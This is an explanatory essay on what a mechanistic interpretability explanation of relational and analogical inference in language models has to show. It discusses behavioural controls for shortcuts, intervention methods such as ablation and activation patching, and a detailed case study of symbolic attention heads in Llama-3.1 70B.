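# What a mechanistic explanation of relational inference in language models must show

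## What is relational inference, and what would explain it mechanistically?

Relational inference means working out a relation from some given items and then using it to reach a conclusion about other items. For example, a reader who knows the books can complete the sentence "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to" by noticing that Austen wrote *Persuasion*, looking for whoever wrote *1984*, and answering "George Orwell". Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, complete many sentences of this kind correctly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain such behaviour by finding the parts of a network that produce it and working out what each part does. Several research groups say they have found parts that produce relational inference, but they have to establish a good deal to support that claim.

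Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, and from prompts that the model answers immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Each finding is established only for the model, task and way of answering that were tested, so any broader claim needs its own argument.

The Austen example, from *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025), requires three steps that are easy to conflate. The model has to extract the relation "author of" from the first pair, carry it past the word "as" to the place where the answer must appear, and apply it to *1984*. Each step can fail separately. Lee and colleagues took analogies that three models had got wrong and replaced the first pair with one from an analogy that the model had got right, keeping the relation the same. This corrected 32 to 38 percent of the errors, depending on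 the model, so in those cases the problem was extraction. For the remaining errors, they copied the model's internal state at "Jane Austen" into the position of "as", which corrected another 26 to 38 percent. In those cases, the model seems to have extracted the relation but failed to carry it to where it was needed.

The second range is generous, since it comes from whichever combination of layers worked best. The models (Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. Still, between 38 and 50 percent of the errors remained after both repairs, whereas people usually find a relation easy to apply once they have it. An account of extraction alone would therefore leave out much of what causes these models' errors, and presumably much of what produces their correct answers.

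### Relations, roles and the idea of structure-mapping

A relation is a link that can hold between many different sets of items. "Author of", for example, links Austen to *Persuasion* and Orwell to *1984*. Each place in a relation is a role, here the writer and the work, and whatever occupies it is its filler. In psychology, *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) distinguishes attributes, such as LARGE(x), which has one place, from relations, such as COLLIDE(x, y), which has two. Gentner calls a relation higher-order when its fillers are themselves relations, as when one collision causes another.

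Gentner's theory is the main source of the idea that an analogy matches relations and ignores surface features. Someone who hears that the hydrogen atom is like the solar system pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet. They then drop attributes, such as the sun being yellow, and keep relations such as "revolves around". They also keep "more massive than" but not "hotter than". Gentner argues that this is because people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, in this case the one that links mass, attraction and orbit. The theory also explains why 3:6::2:4 is no better an analogy than 3:6::200:400. Only the relation "twice as great as" matters, so it makes no difference that 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

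Gentner's theory explains how people interpret a comparison once they have it in front of them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy* describes it as one early theory of mapping among others, and adds that people tend to go by surface features when they retrieve a similar case from memory, though other researchers later disputed this. The theory also assumes that knowledge comes as networks of explicit propositions, which we can't assume about a neural network. We can safely carry over its standard for tests, which is that a task meant to measure relational inference should offer a tempting wrong answer that shares surface features but lacks the relation.

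### The tasks

Researchers use several types of task, which are difficult for different reasons. The Austen sentence is a proportional analogy, of the form "A is to B as C is to D". Completing it requires stored knowledge about *1984* as well as reasoning. Story analogies require matching whole situations. For example, in one story someone misses a train but runs into a dear friend, and in another someone gets injured but comes back stronger. The stories share almost no words, but both illustrate that a misfortune can bring something good. Lee and colleagues gave models a source story and two candidates, one analogous and one that merely reused similar nouns. They counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the analogous story in both orders of presentation.

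Identity rules specify which items in a sequence repeat. In an ABA pattern the third item repeats the first ("ga ti ga"), and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second ("ga ti ti"). After a few ABA examples, a model that receives "wo fe" should continue with "wo". Because the syllables are arbitrary, stored knowledge about them doesn't help, and the model has to track which syllable fills which role.

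In relational match-to-sample, the subject sees a sample and picks the option that shows the same relation. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) tests models that take images and text on a version in which object similarity and relational similarity favor different options. One sample shows three red squares and the other three blue triangles, so they share only their number. The relational option is three green circles, and the other option is five red squares, which matches the objects in the first sample but not the number. Three leading models that had reached ceiling on relations of order scored below it on this one, so strong performance on one relation does not reliably predict performance on another.

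Inferring a relation from a chain of others requires composition. If Ruth is Omar's mother and Omar is Lena's father, then Ruth is Lena's grandmother. The text states the first two relations outright, so they are easy to extract. The main difficulty is joining them through Omar, who is the child in one and the father in the other.

### The parts of a transformer

Language models of this kind are transformers, and only a few of their parts matter for what follows. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the standard picture. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models above. A layer adds to the vector at each position and leaves the old content in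 the sum:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l, aₗ is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and mₗ is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can split it into the contributions of individual components, with some approximation for a rescaling step called layer normalisation, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Without this property, it would make little sense to ask what a single head contributed.

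Attention heads move information between positions. At each position a head computes a query, compares it with a key at that position and at every earlier one, and gives more weight to the positions that match better. It then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the residual stream. An MLP layer transforms the information at each position separately, and several studies link MLP layers to recalling facts. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

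In the Austen sentence, the evidence for "author of" is in the first pair, but the answer has to appear after the final "to". Only attention heads move information between positions, so they must carry what the model needs from one place to the other. The architecture does not determine which heads do this, or whether they carry the relation itself or a set of facts about Austen. Lee and colleagues blocked the final position of Qwen2.5-14B from attending to particular earlier words. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers hurt the answers, while blocking "Persuasion" made little difference. Any information the model needed from the first title had apparently moved to other positions by then.

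That experiment is an intervention. An activation is the set of numbers that a component produces while the model processes one input. To intervene on it, a researcher overwrites those numbers partway through a run and lets the rest of the computation continue from the altered values. Barez and colleagues define the effect of intervening on a set of components S, for an input x, as a difference:

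effect(S, x) = M(x) − M(x with S replaced)

M can be any measure of the behaviour. For the Austen sentence, it might be the logit of "George" minus the logit of "Jane". If this difference is 5 in the original run and 1 after we overwrite one head's output, that head's effect is 4. The result depends heavily on what we replace the output with. Ablation removes the component's contribution by using zeros or an average value. Activation patching uses values from a run on a different prompt, which bring in some of that prompt's content.

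### What makes an explanation mechanistic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that many philosophers of science now accept: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for the phenomenon. A good small example from interpretability is the induction circuit, which Rai and colleagues describe in a toy language model. A circuit is a set of components and connections that carry out a task together. The induction circuit continues repeated text. If "Mr D urs ley" appears earlier in a passage, the circuit leads the model to predict "urs" after a second "Mr D".

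The induction circuit has two parts, both attention heads. The first adds information about the previous token to each position. The second uses this information to find the position after the earlier "D", and raises the score of the token there. The circuit also depends on how these parts are organised. The first head must be in an earlier layer than the second, because the second can only use information that is already in the residual stream.

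A mechanism is always for something in particular, so Qwen2.5-14B as a whole doesn't have one, though there may be one for how it completes "author of" analogies about books it knows. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that careful behavioural work is part of the explanation from the start, because it establishes what needs explaining and rules out some candidate mechanisms before anyone examines the network's internals. They also doubt that there is only one correct way to divide a network into parts. A biologist can describe an organ or its cells, and both descriptions can be correct. Similarly, an account in terms of attention heads need not conflict with one in terms of directions in the residual stream.

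The best-known test of whether a component belongs to a mechanism is mutual manipulability, which the philosopher Carl Craver proposed in 2007 with neuroscience in mind. A component passes if it is part of the system, some change to its activity changes the behaviour of the whole, and some change to the behaviour of the whole changes its activity. For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* backs away from a tap on the head. If silencing a certain touch neuron stops the worm from reversing, and tapping the worm makes that neuron fire, then the neuron is part of the mechanism for reversing. Craver treats passing the test as sufficient for belonging to the mechanism, but not necessary. If neither manipulation works, the component is irrelevant, and if only one works, the test doesn't settle the question.

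Critics found something incoherent in the requirement that the whole change the part. An intervention on a cause must not touch the effect by some other route, and nobody can alter the behaviour of a whole without altering some of its parts in the same stroke. In 2021 Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, rewrote the test to meet the objection. They describe the behaviour as a process that runs from starting conditions to an end state, with the parts in between, and they match up three experiments:

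- Inhibition: set up the starting conditions, suppress the part, and see whether the end state changes.
- Stimulation: drive the part directly, and see whether the end state follows.
- Activation: set up the starting conditions, and see whether the part becomes active as the end state comes about.

None of these involves a whole acting on its own part. Şerban (2026) replies in *Rethinking interlevel experiments* that the revision works but reduces the special relation between part and whole to causal mediation, so that being a component just means lying on a causal path between input and output. This may matter less for interpretability researchers than for philosophers, because a language model has a prompt as input, logits as output and layers in between, and researchers can read and overwrite its activations at will. Inhibition corresponds to ablation, and stimulation corresponds to patching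 or adding an activation. For the activation experiment, researchers run the model on prompts that require the relation and record what the component does.

The activation experiment, though, needs a control set of prompts that involve no relation. Without it, a part of the model that does something much simpler could be mistaken for a mechanism specific to relations. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the smallest part of a model that could predict the next token from the current token alone. In a model with a billion parameters, fewer than 0.2 percent of the parameters were enough to reproduce these crude predictions closely, and removing such subnetworks drastically damaged the models' predictions in general. Removing one would almost certainly ruin analogies too, and it would be active on every analogy prompt because it is active on every prompt.

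### The conditions

Mutual manipulability is a criterion for whether a component belongs to a mechanism. Researchers who claim to have explained relational inference are also claiming that the behaviour is relational, that the component is specific to this relation rather than used for text in general, and usually that the model follows a particular procedure. They also tend to generalize about models or relations after testing only a few. The table lists the conditions that must hold for such claims to be true.

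| Condition | Question it answers | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| A real relational behaviour | Does the model reach its answers by way of the relation? | Explaining an inference that never takes place, because the model recalls "Orwell" from "1984" alone or picks the option that looks similar |
| Presence | Do the activations carry information about the relation? | Crediting a component with a relation that its activations do not distinguish from others |
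| Necessity | Does the behaviour fail, under stated conditions, without the component? | Taking a bystander that happens to carry the information for a working part |
| Sufficiency | Does supplying the component produce the behaviour, given a stated remainder of the model? | Taking one link in the chain for the whole mechanism |
| Specificity | Does the effect depend on this relation? | Mistaking general damage, the identity of the items or the prompt format for the relation |
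| Generalisation | Does the explanation hold for items, relations, formats, tasks or models on which nobody built it? | Describing one set of prompts and calling it an ability |
| Match of algorithm | When researchers swap the values that the proposed procedure uses, does the output change as the procedure predicts? | Finding the right parts and attributing the wrong computation to them |

The conditions are less independent than they look in a table, but a circuit can still meet one without meeting another. Chang and Bergen point out that a circuit which alone performs one sub-step of a task is necessary but not sufficient, while a circuit that duplicates work done elsewhere is sufficient but not necessary. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers rarely find a circuit that is small, necessary and sufficient, and a typical circuit accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the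 behaviour. Failing one condition therefore limits what we can claim for an explanation but does not invalidate it.

Researchers have not agreed on a checklist, and some rows are better established than others. Tests of presence were already common between 2016 and 2019, and ablation is routine. Tests of sufficiency are also common, but researchers define sufficiency differently. Barez and colleagues keep the circuit intact and replace the activations of everything outside it with values from another run. Chang and Bergen want the circuit to produce the behaviour when added to a minimal network that is already well understood. Researchers have only recently asked every study to report a specificity score, measured against a set of control behaviours. Barez and colleagues include this score in a 2026 framework that they describe as a starting point. Checks on the algorithm have their own formal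 theory, called causal abstraction.

The lack of a common standard can leave researchers with no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two research teams that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and reached explanations that both looked valid but could not both be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's proposal gives great weight to simplicity, which is not among the five dimensions that Barez and colleagues want every study to report.

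## How can one tell that a model infers the relation at all?

A model can complete the Austen analogy correctly without using the first pair, by producing the name that most often appears near *1984* in its training text. Researchers who ablate attention heads until the answer disappears will find components with real effects whether or not the model takes this shortcut. If it does, those components recall a fact about *1984* and don't carry out the analogy, however careful the ablations were.

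A similar problem arose with word vectors, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers. Researchers tested the vectors on analogies such as "debug is to debugging as scream is to ___". They subtracted the vector for "debug" from the vector for "debugging", added the vector for "scream", and took the nearest remaining word as the answer. Good scores seemed to show that the vectors encode a relation as a consistent offset, the same step from any verb to its "-ing" form. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, left out the first pair and returned the nearest neighbour of the third word. On plurals, this gave the right answer 70 percent of the time, and applying the offset backwards gave it 45 percent of the time. The standard method beat these baselines in every category, so the offset contributed something, but much of the score on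 plurals only reflected how close a noun's vector lies to its plural's.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a way of reaching the right answer without inferring the relation. For example, a model could recall "Orwell" from "1984" alone, or rely on loose word association, since words on the same topic tend to appear together whatever relation links them.

Copying is harder to notice. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), an interpretability study, includes puzzles in which "b c d" becomes "a c d": the first letter moves back by one and the other two stay the same. With two worked examples in the prompt, a Gemma model always got the unchanged third letter right but got the first letter right only 23.6 percent of the time. An average score across letters would have been fairly high, even though the model usually missed the only letter that depends on the relation. The study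 therefore counts an answer as correct only if all three letters are correct.

In multiple-choice tasks, a model may favour the first option or a particular letter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 18 story analogies in both answer orders. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first and 13 when it came second, whereas people scored 78 percent either way. A model that always picked the first of two stories would score 50 percent if each order were scored separately. Lee and colleagues count an item as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders, so the same model would score zero, and random guessing would score 25 percent. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 55 percent by that rule, so position bias can't explain its success.

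### Filtering the items

Lee and colleagues also tried to remove shortcuts from their proportional analogies before looking inside the models. They took pairs from a large database and discarded relations that allow several answers ("interested in") or change over time ("head of state"). They then combined pairs that share a relation into 50,000 analogies, and ran each model through further checks. For the Austen item, these work as follows:

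- **Knowledge.** The model must complete both "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is". If it doesn't know who wrote *1984*, its failure on the analogy tells us nothing about analogical reasoning.
- **Second entity removed.** The model receives "Persuasion is to as 1984 is to". If it still answers "George Orwell", it didn't need Jane Austen, and the item goes.
- **First pair removed.** The model receives only "1984 is to". If it answers "George Orwell" here, the title alone is enough, and again the item goes.

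The knowledge check left only about 3 to 5 percent of the original analogies. Lee and colleagues list 1,733 for Llama-2-13B, 1,753 for Gemma-7B and 2,600 for Qwen2.5-14B. For each model they sampled 500 analogies that it had completed correctly and 500 that it had not, so accuracy on the final set is 50 percent by design. The set is useful for comparing successes with failures, but not for estimating how often the model succeeds.

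These filters are much better than nothing, but they leave gaps. "Persuasion is to as 1984 is to" is ungrammatical, so a model might fail on it because the prompt is odd, even if the association is strong enough to produce the answer in a normal sentence. The filters also look only at the model's top answer. If "Orwell" is a close second when the prompt is "1984 is to", the item passes, and the first pair then needs to raise the probability of "Orwell" only slightly. "Jane Austen" could do that merely by suggesting that the answer is a person.

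One way to test whether a model uses the relation is to keep the third item fixed and change the relation. The answer to "The Godfather is to Francis Ford Coppola as Jaws is to" is Steven Spielberg, the director. If we replace Coppola with Nino Rota, who composed the music, the answer becomes John Williams. Both answers are people closely associated with *Jaws*, so a model that gets both versions right must be using something about the first pair beyond the fact that it contains a person.

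### Items that block shortcuts

Researchers can also build items on which the shortcuts fail. Arbitrary tokens, like the syllables in the ABA and ABB patterns, rule out recall but not copying, since a model that repeats either syllable of "wo fe" at random will complete an ABA pattern correctly half the time. Labels can be invented too. If the prompt calls matching pairs "dax" and non-matching pairs "wug", the model has no useful associations with the labels and has to learn what they mean from the examples.

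Held-out combinations test whether a model can join pieces that it has met only separately. This requires control over what the model learned, which researchers rarely have over a commercial model's original training but can have over further training. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, then asked them questions that required combining two facts without writing out any steps. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other already known. Success with familiar facts is therefore weak evidence that a model can chain any two facts it has learned.

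A lure is a wrong answer that resembles the sample on the surface, such as the red squares in the match-to-sample task. Lures can fail if the right answer also resembles the sample on the surface, as happened with the 18 stories that Lewis and Mitchell took from older psychological research. Each wrong option has the same characters and events as the right one but different causes. In one source story, a mule wants to find out whether some pears are rotten but can't reach them. In the correct match, a girl wants to find out whether some records are bad but can't afford them. Lewis and Mitchell noticed that the correct stories often followed the source sentence by sentence, while the wrong ones didn't. When they rewrote the correct stories to remove this parallel, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86 to 72 percent and people's from 78 to 70. Eighteen stories are too few to show that GPT-4 relied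 on the parallel more than people did.

### The dispute over altered alphabets

The best-known argument about shortcuts in analogy concerns letter strings. Told that "a b c d" becomes "a b c e" and asked to change "i j k l" in the same way, most people answer "i j k m". Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3 with 57 students on such puzzles, which involved six types of change, such as replacing a letter with its successor or sorting a jumbled sequence. GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students', and it tended to do worse on the same types of problem as they did. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without being trained on them.

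GPT-3 may have relied on its familiarity with the alphabet, which it had seen countless times. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed a general way to check for this by changing a familiar assumption while keeping the procedure the same, for example by asking for arithmetic in base 9. Performance should hold up if the model uses a general procedure and drop if its procedure depends on the usual conditions. Hodel and West (2023), in their *Response* to the GPT-3 study, applied this idea to letter strings by scrambling the alphabet and printing the new order in the prompt.

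Lewis and Mitchell did this more systematically, with 28 scrambled alphabets and several made of symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all alphabets, people got 75 percent right, GPT-3 49 percent and GPT-4 45 percent. People did about equally well whatever the alphabet, but the models got worse, especially with symbols. GPT-4 was always right when asked directly which letter came next, so an inability to read the new alphabets doesn't explain the decline.

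*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) replies to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. It argues that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to convert letters into positions, and that language models are bad at counting. When Webb, Holyoak and Lu let GPT-4 run code, it found the positions with code and performed about as well as people. GPT-4 did equally well on a new alphabet, so it had not simply memorised published problems.

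Lewis and Mitchell dispute that these problems require counting. In Hodel and West's alphabet, "b f z t" becomes "b f z n", and the solver must change "p d i c" in the same way. The answer is "p d i s" because "s" follows "c", and the solver doesn't need to know that "c" is the 24th letter. They seem right about this problem, though counting may help when the rule skips a letter. Webb and colleagues' experiment also changed more than the ability to count. They told the ordinary GPT-4 to give only its answer, whereas the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning, which may account for some of the improvement.

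The reply's stronger point is that some errors follow a valid alternative rule. For example, if "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w", the intended rule is to sort the letters by the scrambled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters explains the change equally well. A model that swaps those letters in a new string gets no credit, although it inferred a relation and applied it. Of the 50 errors GPT-4 made with code, 23 (46 percent) followed such a rule, compared with 39 percent of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

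The scores in this dispute are now out of date. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five newer models on Webb and colleagues' scrambled-alphabet problems. GPT-5.4 got 99 percent right when the rule involved adjacent letters and 97 percent when it involved letters two places apart. People had scored 51.5 percent on the second kind. The other models' scores on those problems ranged from 29.5 percent (GLM-5.3) to 85 percent (Kimi-K3). The best models can clearly solve problems with altered alphabets, but not all newer models do well.

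This doesn't show that Webb and colleagues were right about GPT-3, or settle how GPT-5.4 solves the problems. The problem set had been public for about two years, so newer models may have trained on it, in which case the scrambled alphabets would no longer be unfamiliar to them. GPT-5.4 also achieved these scores at a high reasoning-effort setting, while most interpretability studies examine models that answer immediately.

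### When the choice of items hides a shortcut

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) controlled all the training data by training a small GPT-2 model from scratch. They trained it on problems such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, what is c?", which it had to answer immediately. The arithmetic was modulo 23 so that every number was a single token, and the test problems excluded calculations whose earlier steps overlapped with those in training.

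When the equations always appeared in the order of calculation, a model trained on problems of up to five steps got 100 percent right at those lengths, 99 percent at six steps and nearly 90 percent at seven. Activation patching suggested that it computed each intermediate result and passed it to the next step. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the equations in training, accuracy on five-step problems was about 40 percent.

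In the example above, a model can get the answer by stringing the numbers together, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, without working out a or b. This fails if the second equation is "b = 3 − a", because the sign of each number in a then flips. On five-step problems in forward order, the model trained on shuffled equations got 92 percent right when no equation subtracted a variable, 20 percent when one did and 4 percent when two did. Subtracting a variable is not especially hard in itself, since the model trained on ordered equations did almost as well on problems with many such subtractions as on those with few.

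Patching supported this diagnosis. In a larger, pretrained GPT-2 that Lin and colleagues trained on shuffled equations, the positions that held variables had no effect on the answer unless a variable was subtracted, in which case that variable's position mattered. A researcher who used only problems without a subtracted variable could therefore have found a clean, repeatable circuit for combining numbers and mistaken it for one that composes relations.

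Test items should include cases where swapping two fillers between roles changes the answer. Subtraction meets this condition, but addition doesn't, because a + 3 equals 3 + a. The order of the premises should also vary. Lin and colleagues point out that even their near-perfect model had no need to track variable names, because each variable always came from the step just before. Similarly, if a test of family relations always puts the grandmother first and the grandchild last, a model can answer without working out who is whose parent.

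Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to about 30 percent as the number of subtracted variables rose from zero to two. It did better than that even on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables. They infer that GPT-4o also takes the shortcut, which is plausible, but they did not examine its internal computation, so the evidence is weaker than for the small models.

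Newer models are much better at answering multi-step questions without first writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* uses questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The answer is radon, because Tesla died at 86. Few texts mention Tesla and radon together, so association is unlikely to help. Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of two-step questions and 34 percent of three-step questions right. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports a further large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. These models may not share GPT-4o's weakness, and the older open-weight models in most interpretability studies may not share their strengths, so researchers have to test for shortcuts in the same model that they intend to explain.

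### What behaviour can establish about the inside of a model

Behavioural tests can rule out shortcuts. If a shortcut predicts the wrong answer on a set of items and the model consistently gives the right one, the model is not relying on that shortcut there. Failures are also informative, but they need more interpretation. Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT-4 grids of digits with one cell missing, and its accuracy fell from 81 to 48 percent when they moved the gap away from its usual place in the bottom right corner. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference. GPT-4's procedure apparently depended more on the layout of the grid than on the digits. This is useful to know before looking for a mechanism, but GPT-4 may still have found the relation when the gap was in its usual place.

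Behaviour alone cannot distinguish between procedures that give the same answers. In the problem where "c" has to become "s", a model could convert "c" to 24, add one and convert 25 back to a letter. It could also find "c" in the alphabet printed in the prompt and copy the next letter, which is roughly what an induction circuit does. Both procedures solve every problem of this type, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy scores do not identify the process behind an answer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* discards the prompts that a model gets wrong before patching, but this does not resolve the ambiguity, because either procedure would get the remaining prompts right.

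## What does a tested explanation look like in one case?

Procedures that give the same answers may rely on different parts of a model, so researchers can try to tell them apart by intervening on those parts. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did this for the ABA and ABB rules in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They proposed a three-stage procedure, searched for the attention heads that carry out each stage, and tested the proposal in several ways. Co-author Taylor Webb also led the studies that defended GPT-3's performance on letter strings.

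Yang and colleagues' main model was Llama-3.1 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 attention heads, or 5,120 in all. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a rule and a third without its last item, which the model had to supply immediately. The items were drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, so many are meaningless fragments of words. One prompt gives "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", then begins the third example with "ks ixe". The rule is ABA, so the answer is "ks". If the examples had followed ABB, the answer would have been "ixe".

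The model got 95 percent of 2,000 such prompts right, whereas random copying would get 50 percent. Cognitive scientists have used rules like these to argue that people process symbols, including in a 1999 study of seven-month-old infants. The task is very simple, though, since its only relation is sameness and the answer is always in the prompt.

### From tokens to roles and back

In the proposed procedure, the first item of an example has role A and the second has role B. The third item takes the role of whichever earlier item it repeats.

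Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, assign the third item its role. At the end of "iac ilege iac", such a head compares the third item with the earlier tokens and matches it to the first. The head then adds information about the match's position in the example, but not about which token matched. This marks the third item as "same as the first", or role A. The third item of "ptest yi ptest" gets the same mark, although the two examples share no tokens. The idea comes from the abstractor, a transformer variant designed to pass on relations between tokens without the tokens themselves. Nobody built Llama that way, so if it does something similar, it learned to during training.

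Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, act at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They attend to the third item of each complete example, where they pick up role A, and predict role A for the missing item. An ordinary induction head would not help here, because it relies on an earlier copy of the current text, and neither "ks" nor "ixe" has appeared before. At this point the model represents that the answer is the first item, but not that the first item is "ks".

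Retrieval heads in the later layers use the predicted role as a query, match it with the first item of "ks ixe", and copy that token, which raises the logit of "ks". Role A therefore works like a pointer in a computer program, which gives the location of a value without containing it.

This last stage works only if the position of "ks" also carries the information that "ks" has role A. Yang and colleagues assume this, citing earlier evidence that language models add index vectors to the items they must track. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports something similar in models that take images. Some heads in these models compute an index for an object's position, and others use the index to retrieve the object's features. Neither finding establishes that Llama links items to indices when it applies ABA rules.

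### Paired prompts

Suppose we patch a head's output from a run with a different answer, and the model switches to that answer. The head may have carried the role, or it may simply have carried the answer. Yang and colleagues chose pairs of prompts that separate these possibilities:

| Condition | Original prompt | Source of the patch | Answer if the head carries a role | Answer if the head carries a token |
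|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe → **ks** | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks → **ks** | ixe | ks |
| Token | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe → **ks** | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ixe ks → **ixe** | ks | ixe |

In the abstract condition, the correct answer to both prompts is "ks", but "ks" has role A in the original prompt and role B in the other. Patching a head that carries only the token "ks" changes nothing. Patching a head that carries the role brings in role B, which belongs to "ixe" in the original prompt, so the predicted answer is "ixe". Neither prompt produces that answer by itself, so it is hard to explain as a copy.

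In the token condition, both prompts follow ABA and differ only in the order of the last two items. The answer's role is A in both, so patching a head that carries the role should leave the answer unchanged, while patching a head that carries the token should change it to "ixe".

To find symbol abstraction heads, the researchers patched at the third item of each complete example in the abstract condition. They looked for symbolic induction heads at the last position of the prompt in the same condition, and for retrieval heads at that position in the token condition. The names imply more than this test shows. Any head counts as a "symbolic induction head" if its output at the last position shifts the answer towards the item with the other role. Since role B always belongs to the second item, a head that carried the instruction "copy the second item" would also pass.

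They measured each shift with a causal mediation score, which compares the logits of the two candidate answers before and after patching. For the pair above, it is:

score = (L′(ixe) − L′(ks)) − (L(ixe) − L(ks))

Here L is a logit in the original run and L′ is the same logit after patching. Suppose the logits for "ks" and "ixe" are 12 and 8 in the original run, and 9 and 11 in the patched run. The score is (11 − 9) − (8 − 12) = 6, and the model now outputs "ixe".

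Real heads have much smaller effects. In the plots for Llama-3.1 70B, the scales for single heads stop at about 0.5 for symbol abstraction, 1 for symbolic induction and 1.2 for retrieval. If "ks" began four points ahead, a score of 1 would still leave it three points ahead, so the answer would not change. A positive score means that a head pushes the output in the predicted direction, but the push may be too small to change the answer.

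The scores are averages over 200 prompts, half for each direction of patching. To decide which heads to count, Yang and colleagues randomly swapped the "before" and "after" values 5,000 times. They then set a threshold high enough that the probability of even one head exceeding it by chance was less than 5 percent. The study's less careful first version used only 20 prompts for patching, and some of its analyses simply took the ten highest-scoring heads of each type.

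They also patched whole layers, one position at a time, before they examined single heads. In the abstract condition, patching had an effect at the third items in early layers and at the last position in middle layers. In the token condition, it had an effect at the last position in later layers. These results fit the proposed order well, and they didn't depend on first choosing heads that fit.

### What the heads attend to and represent

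The proposal also predicts where each type of head attends, and the average attention patterns largely matched these predictions. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item of an example to the first item under ABA and to the second under ABB. Symbolic induction heads attended from the last position to the third items of the complete examples. Retrieval heads attended from the last position to "ks" under ABA and to "ixe" under ABB. The patterns for symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were clearer for the second example than for the first, so these heads seem to benefit from having already processed one example.

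Attention patterns show which positions a head draws on, but not what information it takes from them. To investigate this, Yang and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which compares how similar a component's outputs are across inputs with how similar a hypothesis predicts they will be. They made four prompts from each of 40 sets of tokens, so that each candidate answer appeared in each role. If a head's output represents roles, it should be similar for any two prompts whose answer has role A, whatever the token. If it represents tokens, it should be similar for any two prompts with the answer "ks", whatever the role.

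For symbolic induction heads, the observed similarities correlated at 0.69 with the pattern predicted for roles and at 0.03 with the pattern predicted for tokens. Retrieval heads showed the reverse, at 0.11 for roles and 0.35 for tokens. For symbol abstraction heads, the correlations were 0.56 for roles and 0.24 for tokens, so their output retains some information about which token is involved.

The analysis also corrected one detail of the procedure. An ordinary induction head uses the previous token to find where to attend, so a symbolic one might use the previous role. Alternatively, it might use the position within the example and look up what came third in earlier examples. With two three-item rules, these possibilities predict the same similarities, so Yang and colleagues added four-item rules such as AABA and ABCB. The heads' queries and keys matched position (correlations of 0.63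 and 0.73) much better than the previous role (0.33 and 0.29).

Another result fits the explanation less well. If symbol abstraction heads compare tokens, their queries and keys should both represent tokens. The queries did to some extent, but the keys correlated at 0.62 with roles and only 0.22 with tokens. Yang and colleagues describe the keys as a mixture of the two. That may be right, since even a weak token signal could be enough to find a match, but these correlations don't establish that the heads find matches that way.

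To check whether the remaining token information gets in the way, they also trained a linear classifier to tell role A from role B using the heads' outputs, then tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. It was right more than 98 percent of the time for both symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads, so part of the output represents the role in the same way whatever the tokens. In the first version of the paper, they concluded that the model probably only approximates the proposed procedure, but they leave this question open in the final version.

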